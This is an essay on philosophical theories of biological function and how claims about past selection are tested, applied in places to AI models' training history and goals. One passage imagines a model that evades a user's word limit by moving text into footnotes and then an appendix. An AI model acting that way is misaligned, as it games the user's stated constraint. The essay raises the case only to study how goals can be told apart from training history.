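# Testing claims about the functions and goals of AI systems from their training history

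## What a claim about function or goals says

The function of a thing is what it is for. Biologists ascribe functions to hearts, wings, alarm calls and stretches of DNA, and engineers ascribe them to valves and brake pads. People can ask a valve's designer what the valve is for, but nobody designed the heart. Since the 1970s, philosophers of biology have disagreed about what makes it true that hearts are for pumping blood. According to the selected effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which past selection favoured traits of that type. Critics object that biologists can rarely find out what selection favoured in the past, and defenders reply that this history leaves evidence.

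The dispute is relevant to artificial intelligence because the inner workings of a large AI model come from training rather than being written by hand. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to improve its scores. People who want to know the model's function or goals often reason from what the training favoured. That reasoning conflates several claims that each need a different kind of evidence.

### Effects, functions and malfunctions

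A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. The noise is useful because doctors use it to diagnose disease, but nobody thinks that making it is the heart's function. An account of function has to count pumping as a function and exclude the noise.

An account of function also has to allow for failure. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why a cardiologist calls it diseased. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989) based her argument in *In Defense of Proper Functions* on such examples. A can opener that cannot open a can is still a can opener. Function can't be defined as what most members of a kind manage to do, because the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. Resemblance to working examples isn't enough either, because a piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without being one.

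Philosophers call functions "normative" because of this feature. Most writers on the subject don't use the word to express approval. The spike protein of a virus has the function of getting the virus into cells, even when this harms the patient. Justin Garson uses "normative" to mean only that a trait can fail to perform its function. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, likewise uses "norm" for any measure from which actual things can depart.

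### Definitions that look to the past

Larry Wright's 1973 paper "Functions" set the pattern for historical definitions. Wright proposed that the function of X is F when X is there because it does F, and F is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, and the pumping results from their having hearts. Thumping also results from their having hearts, but it isn't why they have them. *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994) points out that Wright meant his formula to apply equally to intentional and natural selection, so it also covers designed objects such as brake pads.

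The formula seems odd because it explains the heart by its pumping, which is an effect of the heart, and effects come after their causes. Selection can explain how this works. Garson uses the example of zebra stripes, which on the leading hypothesis deter biting flies. Striped zebras in the past suffered less from flies and left more offspring than zebras without stripes, so deterring flies in earlier generations is part of the cause of stripes in this one. Wright did not explain his "because" in this way. Millikan complains that he refused to reduce "because X does F" to "because things like X have done F in the past", and so never explained how one present fact could cause another.

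Later definitions mention ancestors explicitly. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines the function of an organism's trait as whatever earlier instances of the trait did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their reproductive success, counting the help they gave to relatives) and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the trait. The philosopher David Buller suggests that the usual slogan, that a function is whatever a trait was selected for, is shorthand for fuller statements like this one.

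Millikan's definition, from her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, is broader. She wanted a single notion, which she called "proper function", to cover organs, tools, words, customs and signals. In her own rough restatement, an item can have the proper function F in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the properties copied, and exist because they did F. Or it can be the product of a device whose own function is F and which normally achieves F by making such products. A chameleon's skin pattern can have a function in this second way. Even if no ancestor ever had the pattern, its function is concealment because that is the function of the colour-changing mechanism that produced it.

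Millikan adds a requirement that matters for testing such claims. The trait must have spread in competition with alternatives, and its effect must have made the difference. Elliott Sober, another philosopher of biology, described this as the difference between selection of a thing and selection *for* a property. Selection of hearts that pumped was also selection of hearts that thumped, since every heart did both. But there was selection only for pumping, because the noise didn't help animals survive. Someone who claims that a trait has a selected function is therefore claiming that one particular effect, among all those that occurred together, caused the trait's success, which is a stronger claim than that the trait survived or was useful.

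This account easily explains malfunction. Garson observes that a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. A deaf ear still has hearing as its function because it descends from ears that helped their owners by hearing. The same distinction allows a trait to keep a function that is no longer useful. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe the human appendix as an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. It evolved to house bacteria that break down cellulose, which people no longer need to digest. Whether digestion is still the *function* of the appendix depends on the version of the theory. Some versions, including the one Garson describes, count only recent selection, so a trait loses a function if selection for that function stopped long ago.

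Historical definitions of function have a consequence that many people find absurd, and Millikan openly accepts it. If scattered molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump, but it would have no ancestors. On her definition, pumping would therefore not be its function, and nothing in the double could count as defective. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold without being gold. She argues that in the actual world nothing so intricately organised arises without a history of selection, so present structure is a reliable sign of function, much as red litmus paper is a sign of acid.

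### Causal role functions

*Functional Analysis* (Robert Cummins, 1975) starts from a different scientific task. A physiologist often wants to know how a body does something, and is less concerned at that point with how its parts came to be there. The method is to break a complicated capacity of the whole into simpler capacities of the parts, organised in a certain way. An assembly line can make a finished product because each worker can do one small job and the jobs are done in the right order. Each worker's function on the line is the job that appears in this explanation.

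Cummins's general definition makes function relative to an analysis of some capacity of a system. A part functions as an F in the system when it is capable of F-ing there and the analysis adequately explains the capacity partly by appeal to that fact. For example, the heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes. Whether it has this function does not depend on the history of hearts.

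Cummins considers an account of "circulatory noise" in which the beat of the heart explains the throb in the overall sound of the circulation. Everything in the account is true, and he concedes that relative to some such analysis the heart's function may be to throb. But he replies that the analysis is hardly worth giving. Functional analysis is worthwhile when the parts do much simpler things than the whole, and things of another kind, so that the explanation depends on how the parts are organised. A noise made up of smaller noises leaves almost nothing for organisation to explain. He accepts that this makes the appropriateness of function talk a matter of degree, so he does not give critics the sharp line they wanted between functions and mere effects.

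The causal role account also treats failure differently. For Cummins, a part whose function is to pump must be able to pump, so a heart that loses this capacity also loses its causal role function. Millikan gives the example of clouds, which function as producers of rain in the water cycle. A cloud that passes over without raining has not malfunctioned, because producing rain is not its purpose. She also shows that investigators have to make choices that examining the system alone cannot determine. A washing machine cleans clothes, rattles the dishes and warms the room, so they must decide which capacity to analyse, which operating conditions to allow, and whether hot water poured in from a bucket counts as proper input. These choices can be made by reference to the design, as in a manufacturer's diagram, but an investigator seeking only causal role functions has to acknowledge any use of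 the design.

Biologists use both notions. Garson's *How to be a function pluralist* compares two studies. In 2014, Tim Caro and his colleagues wrote about the function of zebra stripes to explain why zebras have them, and gathered data on where tsetse flies had lived in the past. In 2015, Kathleen Prudic and her colleagues wrote about the function of eyespots on butterfly wings to show how the spots now help a butterfly survive, by drawing predators' attacks away from its vital organs. Mixing the two notions can cause trouble. In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, a large project cataloguing the working parts of human DNA, announced that over 80 per cent of the genome was functional, against the popular view that most of it was junk. Critics accused the consortium of confusing what DNA does with what selection favoured it for doing, and the consortium's scientists replied that biology needs both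 senses of the word.

Amundson and Lauder, a philosopher and a biologist, defend the causal role notion of function for anatomy. Anatomists can measure what a muscle is able to do, but Amundson and Lauder argue that the selection that shaped it can rarely be demonstrated. This point is about evidence, and it leaves open whether the historical definition is a good one.

### How engineers train a model

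A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the pre-training of a language model, a program feeds the network text from an enormous collection, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program works out which small change to each weight would have made the actual next token more probable, and makes those changes. Each round of changes is an update, and pre-training consists of a very long series of them. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces whole actions, such as an answer, a move in a game or a repair to a piece of software, and a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores them. The score is the reward, and the updates make higher-scoring actions more probable. Reward is a number used to calculate updates; the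 model need not receive it the way a dog receives a biscuit. From time to time the engineers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which lets them examine or restart the model as it was then. A model's training history consists of the data, objectives, rewards, updates and human choices that produced it.

Both notions of function seem to apply to the parts of such a model. Many language models contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a document mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches another "Dr", the head makes "Okafor" more probable. The head functions as a copier relative to the model's capacity to continue repetitive text, and a researcher can check this by switching the head off and measuring how far that capacity shrinks. Calling copying the head's *selected* function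 is a claim about the past, namely that training built up and kept this arrangement of weights because copying improved the model's predictions. The claim also requires that updating weights in this way counts as selection in the relevant sense, which philosophers who extend the theory to learning have reason to consider and others may deny.

The two notions classify breakdowns differently, as they do with hearts. Suppose an engineer compresses the model by rounding its weights so coarsely that the head no longer copies. In Cummins's sense, the head has stopped being a copier, but in the historical sense, if it applies, copying is still the head's function and the head has become defective. The head can also fail while it still copies. If the second "Dr" in the document introduces a Dr Lindqvist, copying makes the wrong name more probable. Millikan allows for this too, since an item may fail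 without being abnormal when the conditions that helped its ancestors to succeed are missing.

### Three questions about one model

A goal is an outcome that a system's present dispositions steer towards across varied situations. If one route to the outcome is blocked, the system finds another, and it still tends to reach the outcome when its surroundings change. This definition doesn't depend on the system's past, so Millikan's accidental double would have goals in this sense from its first minute, though none of its parts would have a selected function.

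Suppose a company trains a model to summarise customers' complaints, and its graders tend to give longer summaries higher scores. A critic concludes that the model's function is to write at length and that length is its goal. This raises the questions of whether the critic's definition of function is right, whether training in fact favoured length, and whether the finished model pursues length.

The training logs cannot settle the question about the definition, and philosophers disagree about what would. Neander defends the historical definition as an analysis of a concept that biologists use. Millikan regards conceptual analysis as confused and offers a theoretical definition, like the statement that gold is the element with atomic number 79. The difference affects which objections count. William Harvey discovered what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, and some philosophers concluded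 that the meaning of "function" cannot involve natural selection. Amundson and Lauder reply that this objection does not count against a theoretical definition, because Harvey did not know the atomic number of gold either.

Whether training favoured length is a question of historical fact. The graders may have liked length itself, or they may have liked completeness and scored longer summaries well because those left less out. The scores, summaries and updates are all evidence on this question, and a philosopher who doesn't find the idea of selected functions useful can still study them.

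Whether the model pursues length depends on what it does now. Suppose a user asks for a single sentence to fit a small screen. If the model writes one short sentence, and does the same across a wide range of such requests, length is not one of its goals, even if graders strongly rewarded it during training. So a person could consistently reject the selected effects theory, accept that training favoured length, and deny that the model pursues it. Conversely, a second model, whose graders never rewarded length, might have acquired a tendency towards it from wordy pre-training text. If that model responds to a word limit by moving the surplus into footnotes, and to a ban on footnotes by adding an appendix, length begins to look like a goal.

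Millikan would disagree with part of this separation. She holds that history determines purposes, including conscious intentions, and that the steering other philosophers describe is only a sign of purpose. Even if we use the word "purpose" her way, we still need to know the model's dispositions to predict what it will do with an unfamiliar request.

### Testing a claim against its rival

People often call claims about past selection untestable without saying what a test would be. On Sober's account, a test compares how probable two rival hypotheses make an observation. Hypotheses seldom yield such probabilities on their own, so the comparison needs background assumptions. Sober requires that people now have good reason to believe these assumptions, and that the reason does not depend on accepting either hypothesis or the observation. He uses the probability of the observation given the hypothesis,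 called the likelihood, because nobody can say how probable most general theories themselves are.

Write H1 and H2 for the hypotheses, A for the background assumptions and O for the observation. The comparison is then a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(O | H1 and A) / P(O | H2 and A)

The observation favours H1 over H2 if the ratio is above 1, H2 over H1 if it is below 1, and neither if it is exactly 1.

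In this version of the earlier summaries example, the numbers are invented. H1 is that the graders rewarded length itself and would prefer the longer of two equally complete summaries 70 per cent of the time. H2 is that they rewarded only completeness and would prefer the longer one 50 per cent of the time. An auditor finds ten pairs in the records that differ only in length, and the graders preferred the longer summary in eight of them. If the judgements were independent, the probability of that sequence of results is 0.7⁸ × 0.3², or about 0.0052, under H1 and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, under H2. The results are therefore about 5.3 times as probable under H1 as under H2.

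The result depends heavily on the assumption that the pairs differed only in length. If the longer summaries were also better written, a grader who didn't care about length might have chosen them just as often, and the advantage of H1 could disappear. The ratio also doesn't account for hypotheses that nobody has proposed, so H1 may beat H2 even when both are false.

A hypothesis can also get a high likelihood ratio because it was made to fit the results. After reading the records, somebody could propose that the graders were bound to choose exactly as they did in each of the ten pairs. That hypothesis gives the results a probability of 1, about 193 times their probability under H1, but the results could not have counted against it because it was built from them. Explanations of what a trait evolved for can go wrong in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by stating the rival hypotheses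 before looking at the results, or by having independent grounds for taking them seriously.

Sebastian Lutz (2010), in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability*, objects that Sober's restrictions on background assumptions are too weak, so almost any theory counts as testable. If Lutz is right, a claim about selection can easily meet Sober's standard. It would still be useful to ask which assumptions a test uses, how well supported they are, and how much the likelihoods differ.

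Sober's standard concerns what people can test *now*, but "untestable" can also mean untestable in principle. Two claims are untestable against each other in principle if no possible observation, under any acceptable assumptions, would be more probable on one than on the other. This is a strong condition, most plausibly met when the two are the same claim in different words, as with "selection favoured pumping blood" and "selection favoured moving blood by pumping". Far more often, some evidence would discriminate between the claims but nobody has it. For example, no examination of the body of Millikan's double could reveal that its heart lacks a history, since by stipulation every molecule is in the right place, but a witness who saw the double appear would know. Similarly, if a company has deleted its graders' scores, the finished weights may be compatible with both a reward for length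 and a reward for completeness, but an outside auditor who found a backup of the scores could tell the two apart.

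## The objection that past selection cannot be identified

Amundson and Lauder accept the selected effects theory as a definition. They describe their reservations as "primarily epistemological" because the definition requires knowledge of the past that anatomists can hardly ever obtain. Their complaint is about what people can test now, not what is testable in principle.

Anatomists can learn a lot about what a body part does without knowing about past selection. In 1965 Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert proposed that the "function" of a muscle or bone should mean the physical and chemical properties that follow from its form. They called what the animal does with the part in its surroundings its "biological role". An anatomist can measure in the laboratory how hard a fish's jaw closes, and someone who watches the fish feeding can learn that it uses the jaw to crush snails. Neither observation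 shows that the fish has such a jaw because its ancestors' jaws crushed snails.

Amundson and Lauder say that an anatomist needs direct evidence to establish that historical claim. The evidence must show that selection acted on the jaw in the population where it arose, and that it did so because the jaw crushed snails. They remark that philosophers simply assert such things about the heart, but anatomists cannot do the same. The evidence is hard to get because the effect that selection favours can change over time, ancient conditions are hard to reconstruct, and selection on one trait alters others.

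### How insect wings began

Their main example is the insect wing. In 1985 Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl used model insects to test what very short wings would have done for an early insect. The short wings gave no aerodynamic advantage, so selection for flight could not have lengthened them while they were still stubs. But they did help raise body temperature, and warm muscles contract faster. On this evidence, wings may have begun as a way of keeping warm, and selection for flight may have started only once they reached a certain size.

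If a wing's selected function is the effect that selection first favoured, the function of insect wings is warming. Amundson and Lauder reject the reply that the early stubs were not yet wings and that selection has always favoured true wings for flight. They answer that stubs and wings are the same structure by descent and form a continuous series of sizes, and that large wings still warm insects today. Nobody can identify the size at which selection for flight took over, and therefore when the function changed.

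Part of this difficulty comes from asking about origins. Most defenders of the theory now define a trait's function only by the selection that has recently maintained it. An anatomist could then identify the selected function of a dragonfly's wing without knowing how wings began. Evidence that dragonflies with damaged flight leave fewer offspring would be more relevant.

Griffiths and Matthewson (2018), in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, accept that the boundary between an old function and a new one is vague. The philosopher Christopher Boorse had asked how long pale moths must live among soot-blackened trees before camouflage stops being the function of their colour. Griffiths and Matthewson add the case of Australia's invasive cane toads. Selection favours large toads with weak immune systems at the front of the invasion, but works against them in the settled populations behind it.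 There is no exact distance from the front at which a weak immune system becomes a dysfunction. Griffiths and Matthewson see no harm in this, because functions change gradually, and doctors already draw lines across continuous differences when they define obesity or diabetes.

A claim about how wings began still needs evidence from the distant past, and later work has complicated the 1985 result. *Biomechanics and ontogeny of gliding in wingless stick insect nymphs (Extatosoma tiaratum)*, published in 2024, suggests that falling and gliding can favour small winglets. When an insect falls at a steady speed u, its weight balances the drag of the air:

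mg = ½ρu²CA, and therefore u = √(2mg / ρCA)

Here m is the insect's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of the air, A the area the body presents to the air, and C a drag coefficient that depends on the body's shape. If an outgrowth adds hardly any weight and increases CA by 10 per cent, the insect falls nearly 5 per cent more slowly. According to the formula, even a tiny outgrowth has some effect, but this does not show that such a small gain would have affected survival. To decide whether the original benefit was warmth or a slower fall, biologists also need to know how large the early insects were and whether they lived anywhere high enough to fall from.

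There is also some doubt about which structure selection acted on. *On the nature of evolutionary explanations* (2024) reports growing support for the view that insect wings arose when an extension of the back fused with an outgrowth from the side of the thorax. The evidence is partly genetic, since mayfly gills and fruit fly wings develop using some of the same genes. If this view is right, selection may have favoured the two structures for different effects before they fused.

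Amundson and Lauder regard the insect wing as a best case for identifying past selection. The physics of moving air is well understood and was the same for ancient insects, so a model can show what a short wing would have done. Many other structures are hundreds of millions of years old and are hard to model this way, especially when only fossils survive. Even in living populations, studies of selection can often be interpreted in several ways.

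### Selection on one trait changes others

A single gene often affects several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. Amundson and Lauder point out that if selection favours only running endurance in lizards, later generations may also have heavier hearts, larger bodies, different levels of muscle enzymes and more eggs. An experimenter in a laboratory knows which trait she selected, but biologists studying a wild population see the averages of many traits change together and have to work out which change selection favoured.

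A standard equation from quantitative genetics makes the problem precise. For two traits:

change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in trait 2 = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Each β measures how strongly selection directly favours that trait. G₁₁ and G₂₂ measure the heritable variation in each trait, and G₁₂ measures how much the two traits vary together for genetic reasons. In an invented example, endurance and heart mass each have a heritable variation of 1 and a shared variation of 0.6. If selection favours only endurance, with a strength of 0.5, endurance rises by 0.5 and heart mass by 0.3. If selection favours only heart mass, with a strength of 0.3, heart mass also rises by 0.3, but endurance rises by 0.18. A biologist could tell these histories apart by measuring both traits, but not by measuring heart mass alone.

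A biologist who measures both endurance and heart mass can still draw the wrong conclusion if selection acted on a trait they did not measure. Suppose selection favours only the level of some enzyme, with a strength of 0.625, and this level has a covariance of 0.8 with endurance and 0.48 with heart mass. Endurance then rises by 0.5 and heart mass by 0.3, exactly as if selection had favoured endurance.

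Amundson and Lauder describe a similar case involving wild insects. Biologists mark the insects and find that those that cannot stay in the air long enough fail to mate, so average flight duration rises over time. The biologists then know which effect selection favours, but, in the paper's words, "we do not know which trait to hang it on". If only wing area increased along with flight duration, they could attribute the longer flights to larger wings. In practice, the muscles, nervous system, enzyme levels and body length would probably all change, and perhaps leg length too. The biologists can rule out leg length because it has no plausible connection with flight. Many candidates remain, and some of them cause others. For example, a change in the proportions of different muscle fibres alters how the whole muscle contracts.

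The objection is more serious for more specific claims. The biologists in the example have good evidence that selection favoured staying in the air, and therefore that staying in the air is a selected function of the insects' flight apparatus as a whole. They have much less evidence for assigning that function to one enzyme. Amundson and Lauder also ask for a demonstration, whereas a test in Sober's sense needs only an observation that is more probable under one history than under a stated rival. Biologists look for such observations in breeding experiments, comparisons between species and patterns in DNA.

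### Harvey and the heart

The objection that Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing of natural selection is directed at the definition itself. Millikan finds arguments of this kind in Wright, Boorse, Ernest Nagel, and John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter. They object either that Harvey didn't know of natural selection or that the definition would make the theory of evolution part of the meaning of an ordinary word.

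The usual reply is that a theoretical definition, like that of gold, need not match what earlier speakers knew. Millikan adds the example of consumption, which doctors diagnosed long before anyone discovered that most of their patients had tuberculosis, a bacterial infection. The doctors were still talking about tuberculosis, and Harvey could likewise have been talking about an effect of selection. Amundson and Lauder extend the reply to anatomy. Biologists in the 1840s knew that a bird's wing corresponds to a human arm, although many of them did not believe that birds and humans share an ancestor, which is what makes this true on the modern definition.

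This is a good answer to the argument from Harvey's ignorance, but it doesn't show that selected effects theorists have found the right theoretical definition. Millikan mentions that jade turned out to be two chemically different minerals, and grants that there was no reason to assume in advance that functions would all be of one kind. She thinks they mostly are, because her definition fits so many of the things people say have functions. Neander, unlike Millikan, is analysing a concept, and can say that it is the concept of modern evolutionary biologists rather than Harvey's. But that makes the usage of modern biologists relevant, and the anatomists who follow Bock and von Wahlert use "function" in another sense.

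Harvey's success also shows that people can find evidence for a function without studying its history. Garson's *Functions and populations* compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, which also depend on origins. A geologist can recognise an igneous rock from its crystals without having watched it cool. In the same way, the heart's present structure is evidence for the history that makes pumping its function. Its valves, chambers and timed contractions are much more probable if selection favoured pumping than if it favoured making a noise.

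This kind of inference works less well for the wing. Its structure is excellent evidence that selection has favoured flight, but poor evidence about whether wing stubs once kept insects warm. Amundson and Lauder are willing to grant that complex working parts always have a history of selection, but they add that selection need not have favoured every effect of every part.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson. Davidson was interested in Swampman's lack of a personal past. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. Critics of the selected effects theory use Swampman, like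 Millikan's accidental double, because he has no ancestors. They find it obvious that Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood, and conclude that functions don't require a history of selection.

Swampman gives no reason to doubt that actual hearts have selected functions, though the example also seems to support the charge that functions are unknowable. Every measurement of Swampman's body is as probable as the same measurement of Davidson's, so the likelihood ratio between an ordinary origin and an origin in the swamp is 1. But Millikan's reply about her double applies here too, because in the real world such complexity is a reliable sign of past selection. The example also has no bearing on how insect wings began.

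The critics' intuition about Swampman's heart needs a separate answer. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, asks whether the disagreement is only about words, like the dispute William James described over whether a man who walks round a tree has gone round a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. Millikan thinks more is at stake, because scientists need groups they can generalise about for a good reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, since frogs inherit copies of genes from a common stock and selection removes many of the harmful departures. Humans have a salivation reflex, so Davidson and his replica, Swampman, probably have one too, but no causal process links the human species to Swampman's reflex. Millikan concludes that Swampman's organs have functions only relative to somebody's interests, so if his brain would make good soup for cannibals,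 that is as much its function as thinking is.

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp*, concedes that Swampman may not belong to any scientific kind, but uses him to test whether scientific explanations depend on selection history. The test is like stripping the colour off a can opener to see whether it still opens cans. Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either laboratory which of the two it has. Both would produce equally good models of how their subject remembers things or finds his way about. Richmond infers that explanations of this sort don't depend on selection history. His main target is the view that brain states represent things because of past selection, but he expects the argument to affect similar views of function.

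When applied to the heart, the experiment favours Cummins's view that a physiologist can explain how blood circulates without asking where hearts came from. It does not bear on why animals have hearts, since Richmond agrees that selection history matters when scientists explain how an organ evolved. Some defenders of the theory think selected functions also have a place in physiology. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists use a notion of normal function to explain how bodies operate. She thinks selected functions can fill this role, even though having a selected function does not itself cause an organ to do anything.

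### History in the rival theories

Critics who appeal to Swampman usually favour a theory of function that they believe does not need history. Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that the main theories of this kind do need it. He requires only that a theory distinguish functions from accidents and allow for dysfunction.

Boorse defines a trait's function as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction among members of the same species, age and sex. Neander objected that a disease could spread until most organs of some type no longer worked. The organ would then make no typical contribution, and nobody would count as diseased. Boorse replied that what is typical depends on a stretch of the past longer than a lifetime or two, perhaps millennia. Garson observes that this makes the theory historical.

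Bigelow and Pargetter define a function as a disposition to improve an organism's fitness in its natural habitat. They accept that after a sudden change, the old habitat still counts as the natural one for a time. If the Arctic ice melts, thick fur keeps its function because the polar bear's natural habitat is still the ice. Garson suspects that "natural habitat" can only mean something like the surroundings in which the species recently did well.

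Causal role theorists have trouble with dysfunction, because a heart that cannot pump does not have pumping as its causal role function. Some say that a heart is defective when it can't do what other hearts do, but if every heart failed at once, the comparison would have to be with hearts of the past. Others appeal to what people want from the part. Garson replies that his hands are not defective for lacking retractable claws, even though he would like them. People would at least have to reasonably expect what they want from the part, and they base such expectations on what hands have usually done.

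These arguments weaken the appeal to Swampman. He belongs to no species with a past and has no natural habitat, so his heart has no function on Boorse's theory, or on Bigelow and Pargetter's, either. The arguments are a much weaker reply to Amundson and Lauder. People can know what hearts have typically done for the past thousand years without knowing whether selection favoured pumping over some rival effect, so the history Boorse's theory requires is easier to recover than the history of selection.

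Amundson and Lauder can also refuse to explain dysfunction, because their causal role functions do not involve purpose. They still need to recognise a malformed heart as a heart, which they do by its anatomy. The muscle cells of a mammal's heart connect at distinctive discs, which are visible under a microscope even if the heart has never pumped. Anatomists group such hearts by common descent, which is also a kind of history, but they can often trace it when they cannot trace selection.

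*Selection is Inescapable*, an essay defending the selected effects theory, mentions that Rita Marley's dreadlocks may have saved her life by slowing a bullet. Hair slows bullets too rarely for that to be one of its functions. But a useful new feature of a heart would not have made a typical contribution when it first appeared either, although Boorse's allies claim an advantage in handling new traits. On the other side, *Rethinking Functions* accepts that selection is important in explaining traits but denies that it has to be part of the definition of function.

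### Disease and recent selection

The dispute matters in medicine because some philosophers hold that a disease involves the failure of some part to perform its selected function. Elselijn Kingma, a critic of this view who was writing about psychiatry, objects that doctors will never have all the evolutionary facts they would need and are lucky to have any. Griffiths and Matthewson reply that she is too pessimistic, at least about bodily disease. For many traits, they argue, it is clear how failure would reduce fitness and that this has helped to maintain the traits recently. Their example is the pale skin of northern Europeans, which evolved, and is still selected for, because the region gets little sunlight and people need it to make vitamin D.

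This reply is convincing for the heart, since anyone whose heart stops will have no more children, but less so for mental traits whose effects on fitness are unclear. Kingma suggests that selection may have favoured attention-seeking behaviour, which would then be a disorder without being a dysfunction. Griffiths and Matthewson answer that people already disagree about whether such behaviour is a disorder, and they leave the matter to future research.

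In 2018, Zachary Ardern criticised accounts of function that rely on recent selection. He argues that selection has played only a limited part in shaping the human genome in the recent past, because human ancestors lived in small populations, where chance has a large influence on which gene variants spread. As a rough rule, chance outweighs selection when a variant changes fitness by less than 1/(2N), where N is the effective size of the population. Geneticists often put N at about 10,000 for human ancestors, so the threshold is about 0.00005. A variant that stopped the heart in childhood would reduce fitness by 1, which is 20,000 times the threshold. Small population size therefore casts no doubt on the claim that selection has kept hearts pumping, but it matters a good deal for the many variants that each slightly change the risk of a common disease.

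Ardern also argues that experiments may never reveal which variants contribute to a disease and what selective history each has. This is Amundson and Lauder's difficulty at the level of genes, where there are far more candidates than organs. But a claim about an organ does not always depend on knowing the variants. Before doctors could inject insulin, children whose bodies had stopped making it soon died. That is good evidence that selection has recently favoured making insulin, whichever variants contributed to the failure.

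His remaining objections are that selection has favoured some disorders and that many common diseases may not reduce fitness. Griffiths and Matthewson replied in 2020 that neither diseases nor their causes are adaptations. Evolutionary medicine attributes many diseases to trade-offs, in which selection favours a variant for one benefit despite the harm it does elsewhere. The harm is a side effect, and on the selected effects theory it is not a function.

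Diseases that hardly affect fitness are harder to handle. If an illness strikes people long after they have raised their children, selection may have done little to keep the affected part working at that age, so its failure might not count as a dysfunction. Better evidence about the past would not remove this mismatch with what patients and doctors care about. Griffiths and Matthewson are prepared to accept some surprising verdicts because they want a definition that improves medical understanding, even if it does not match every existing opinion about what counts as a disease.

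## How biologists test claims about past selection

Biologists can test hypotheses about why zebras have stripes, even though nobody watched selection act on zebras' ancestors. They have suggested that stripes hide zebras from predators, confuse lions during a chase, help zebras recognise each other, cool the body or keep biting flies away. If one of these effects explains the stripes, stripes should produce that effect, and striped animals should live where it is useful.

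### Comparing species

For their 2014 study of zebra stripes, Caro and his colleagues compared seven species of wild horses, asses and zebras, and 20 of their subspecies. They recorded the stripes on each part of the body, mapped where the animals lived, and compared these ranges with maps of woodland, temperature, lions, spotted hyenas and tsetse flies. No maps of horseflies existed, so they mapped the conditions in which horseflies thrive. Caro and Stankowich (2015), in *Concordance on zebra stripes*, give these conditions as temperatures of 15 to 30°C and humidity of 30 to 85 per cent, lasting at least six or seven months.

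Such comparisons have to allow for shared ancestry. If ten related species inherited stripes from one ancestor that lived among horseflies, they count as one case of stripes occurring alongside horseflies rather than ten. Caro's team therefore corrected its statistics for how closely the animals were related. The horsefly conditions matched the presence of stripes almost perfectly on nearly every part of the body, especially the legs, where biting flies prefer to land. Stripes were not linked to woodland, lions or social group size, and only belly stripes were linked to tsetse flies.

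The correction could not make up for stripes having evolved only once in this group of animals, so Caro and Stankowich describe the result as evidence about what *maintains* stripes. That is enough for philosophers who define function by recent selection, but it is weaker evidence of how stripes began.

A comparison can also fail to identify the cause of a trait because two possible causes occur in the same places. In *How the zebra got its stripes* (2015), Brenda Larison and her colleagues compared the stripes of plains zebras at 16 sites. Temperature predicted much of the variation in striping, and they found no evidence that stripes had evolved to avoid predators or biting flies. Caro and Stankowich point out that Larison's team tested for tsetse flies but not for horseflies, which thrive in warm, humid places. The link between temperature and striping could therefore result from selection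 for cooling or for deterring horseflies.

Other evidence counts against the cooling hypothesis. Measured with an infrared camera, the flanks of wild zebras averaged 36.0°C, compared with 34.2°C for impala and 34.1°C for buffalo, although this doesn't show how warm a zebra without stripes would be. *Zebra stripes* (Ireland and Ruxton, 2025) describes more direct tests. One team covered barrels with striped hides and found no cooling, but the hides were dry, so sweat could not evaporate from them. Another team photographed the air rising from hides and found none of the small air currents that the hypothesis predicts.

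### Testing stripes on live flies

Experiments can show whether stripes keep flies away. Caro, Argueta and colleagues (2019), in *Benefits of zebra stripes*, watched horseflies around three captive zebras and nine horses in Somerset, England. Flies circled the two species at rates that did not differ significantly, but they landed 0.26 times a minute on zebras and 1.08 times a minute on horses. A difference in smell could also explain this, as could tail flicking, which zebras did about 112 times a minute, compared with 43 for horses.

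The team therefore put black, white and striped coats on the same seven horses, in random order, for 30 minutes each. Far fewer flies landed on the striped coats. Landings on the horses' bare heads did not differ significantly between coats, so the difference was not due to fewer flies being around when the horses wore stripes. The experiment was imperfect because the coats were made of different fabrics and the observers knew what it was testing.

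Experiments with other materials gave similar results. In *Cows painted with zebra-like striping can avoid biting fly attack* (2019), Kojima, Oishi and colleagues painted white stripes on six black cows. With the stripes, the average number of biting flies fell from 86.7 to 40.2 on the cows' legs and from 42.1 to 15.3 on their bodies. Painting black stripes on the cows made no significant difference, so the smell of the paint was not responsible. In *Zebras of all stripes repel biting flies at close range* (2022), Tombak, Gersick and colleagues let hungry stable flies in Kenya choose between pairs of real animal skins less than a metre away. Flies landed 1,155 times on impala skin, 251 times on plains zebra skin and 239 times on the skin of Grevy's zebra, which has much narrower stripes.

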